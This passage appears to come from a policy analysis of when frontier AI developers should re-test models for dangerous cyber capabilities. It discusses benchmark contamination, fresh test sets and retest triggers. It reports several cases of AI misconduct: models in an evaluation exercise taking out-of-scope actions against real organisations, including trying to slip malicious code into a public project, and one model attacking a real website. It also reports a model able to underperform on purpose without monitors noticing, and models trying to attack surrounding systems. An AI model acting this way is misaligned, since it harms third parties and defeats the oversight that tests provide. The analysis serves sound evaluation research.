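OpenAI's next case took much less time. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated August 7, reported that a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments, had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1.

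The developer imposed stricter security and monitoring because it could not rule out the capability. Confirmation came 25 days later, after experts directed the model at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. If the developer had waited for confirmation, it would have spent most of August without the extra protections.

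Even so, the first warning came somewhat late. OpenAI's response on August 7 included pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so the company was already using the model when it learned how capable it might be. Coding benchmarks would probably have provided a warning too, since OpenAI names agentic coding alongside cybersecurity as an area of large gains. OpenAI does not say when it first ran those benchmarks, so it is unclear how much earlier that warning could have come.

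### A perfect score and a new set of flaws

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the automated tests. The test, described by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, gives the model a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that repaired the flaw. The model must build an attack, and a program then checks for 16 separate abilities, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. As of May, Mythos Preview had reached that last stage on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model had done so in the standard setup.

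A perfect score four months later could reflect a huge gain in skill, but it could also reflect contamination, the presence of test answers in the training data. The flaws in ExploitBench were already public and patched, and people had published attacks on at least some of them. A later model's training data might include those attacks. Recall can't explain every success on the benchmark, since Mythos Preview built a more reliable attack on one flaw than any publicly known. But nobody can tell from the score alone how much of Astra's result came from recall.

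OpenAI therefore assembled a replacement set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and ran both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on it. Astra succeeded much more often and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws, which are the strongest part of the evidence because no training data could have contained them.

Contamination can trigger an unnecessary re-test or hide the need for one. If only the new version has memorised the answers, its score jumps and the developer runs a costly full test. If the old version has memorised them too, both score near 100% and a real gain stays hidden. Testing both versions on the new set removes the first problem and most of the second.

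Fresh sets are small, because only so many suitable flaws appear in a few months. With 20 tasks, each one is worth five percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. Anthropic had the same problem when it updated a benchmark of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Only 12 known attacks postdated the training data of every model it tested. Fresh sets also become outdated, because the training data of a model trained in 2027 may include descriptions of the flaws from summer 2026.

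Anthropic also has models search for flaws that nobody knows about, so they can't succeed by remembering known ones. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. It is hard to measure a capability delta this way because nobody knows how many flaws are left to find. Once the software's developers repair the reported flaws, the next model also faces a different and probably harder search.

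Any trigger that uses scores, on old tasks or new, could also miss a capability gain if the model underperformed on purpose, because the developer would see little or no change in scores. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on September 3, reports that the model could underperform without the company's monitors noticing when instructed to try. OpenAI regards the finding as a reason to develop other ways of checking. The overview gives no sign that Astra held back on its cyber tests.

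### Which triggers would have fired

The table compares four kinds of trigger across the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. It leaves out change events because each model involved new training, so a broad enough list of such events would have called for a retest every time, even for releases with modest gains. Nobody publishes how many minor updates would also have called for one.

| New model and baseline | Compute increment | Capability delta | Three-month limit | Knowledge screen |
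|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, against GPT-5 | Compute not published | Doubtful on programming tests, yes on hacking challenges | Yes, just about | No quiz published |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, against GPT-5.2-Codex | Compute not published | No on hacking challenges or CVE-Bench | No | No quiz published |
| Mythos Preview, against Opus 4.6 | Compute not published | Yes on coding and cyber | No | Probably not, judging by a science quiz |
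| July's research model, against GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably not, if "scale" means compute | No scores published | Unclear | No quiz published |
| Astra, against GPT-5.6 Sol | Compute not published | Yes on cyber, probably on coding | Unclear | No quiz published |

Capability-change triggers worked well when the gain was general and the benchmarks included demanding coding work. They worked worst for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was near a threshold and had two benchmark scores that had almost stopped changing. A calendar trigger would have helped in one of the three cases with usable dates. We cannot tell from the evidence whether the old compute multiples would have caught any of these changes, which is a drawback for a trigger that outsiders were supposed to be able to check.

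### When the test is itself a hazard

A false alarm wastes money and expert time. Since summer 2026, it has also meant unnecessarily running a capable model on attack tasks.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise in July, with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions that went outside the limits of the test and targeted real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

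| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If every run carried the average risk of 10 in 122, a test of ten runs would have a 57% chance of at least one such action. This estimate is rough because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity and some agents reused what others had left behind. AISI warns against reading much into so few events under unusual conditions. The risk also depends on the model, with such actions in about 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

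AISI called the exercise routine. Its purpose was to compare a new test network with an existing one, and no decision about releasing a model depended on it. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access to find out the most that the models could do. These settings are a reasonable choice for testers, but they also added to the risk.

OpenAI (2026) reports that, in the same weeks, one of its models attacked a real website during a separate exercise at Irregular, apparently misidentifying the site as part of the test.

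Safety precautions add to the cost of each re-test. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations that involve both tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Ten runs of AISI's 32-step attack with Opus 4.6 cost $850, so at that rate monitoring would add only about $170. Secure environments are a larger burden. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its systems, and on August 18 a significant number of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to the secure environments.

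Better-behaved models would reduce the hazard, but the evidence on Astra is mixed. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Later in September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models. A developer can't assume from one good result that its next model will stay within the limits of a test.

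This changes how sensitive a trigger should be. When a needless test took up only staff time, a cautious developer could set a low threshold for retesting and accept many false alarms. With a model like Mythos 5, the same policy means more runs in which something can go wrong. Counting compute and giving a knowledge quiz without tools carry almost none of that risk. Hands-on tests carry most of it, but they are also the tests that revealed the gains in every case with published results. To run them often, developers need containment that holds even when the model tries to get around it. AISI has said it will now design its tests on the assumption that a model may try.
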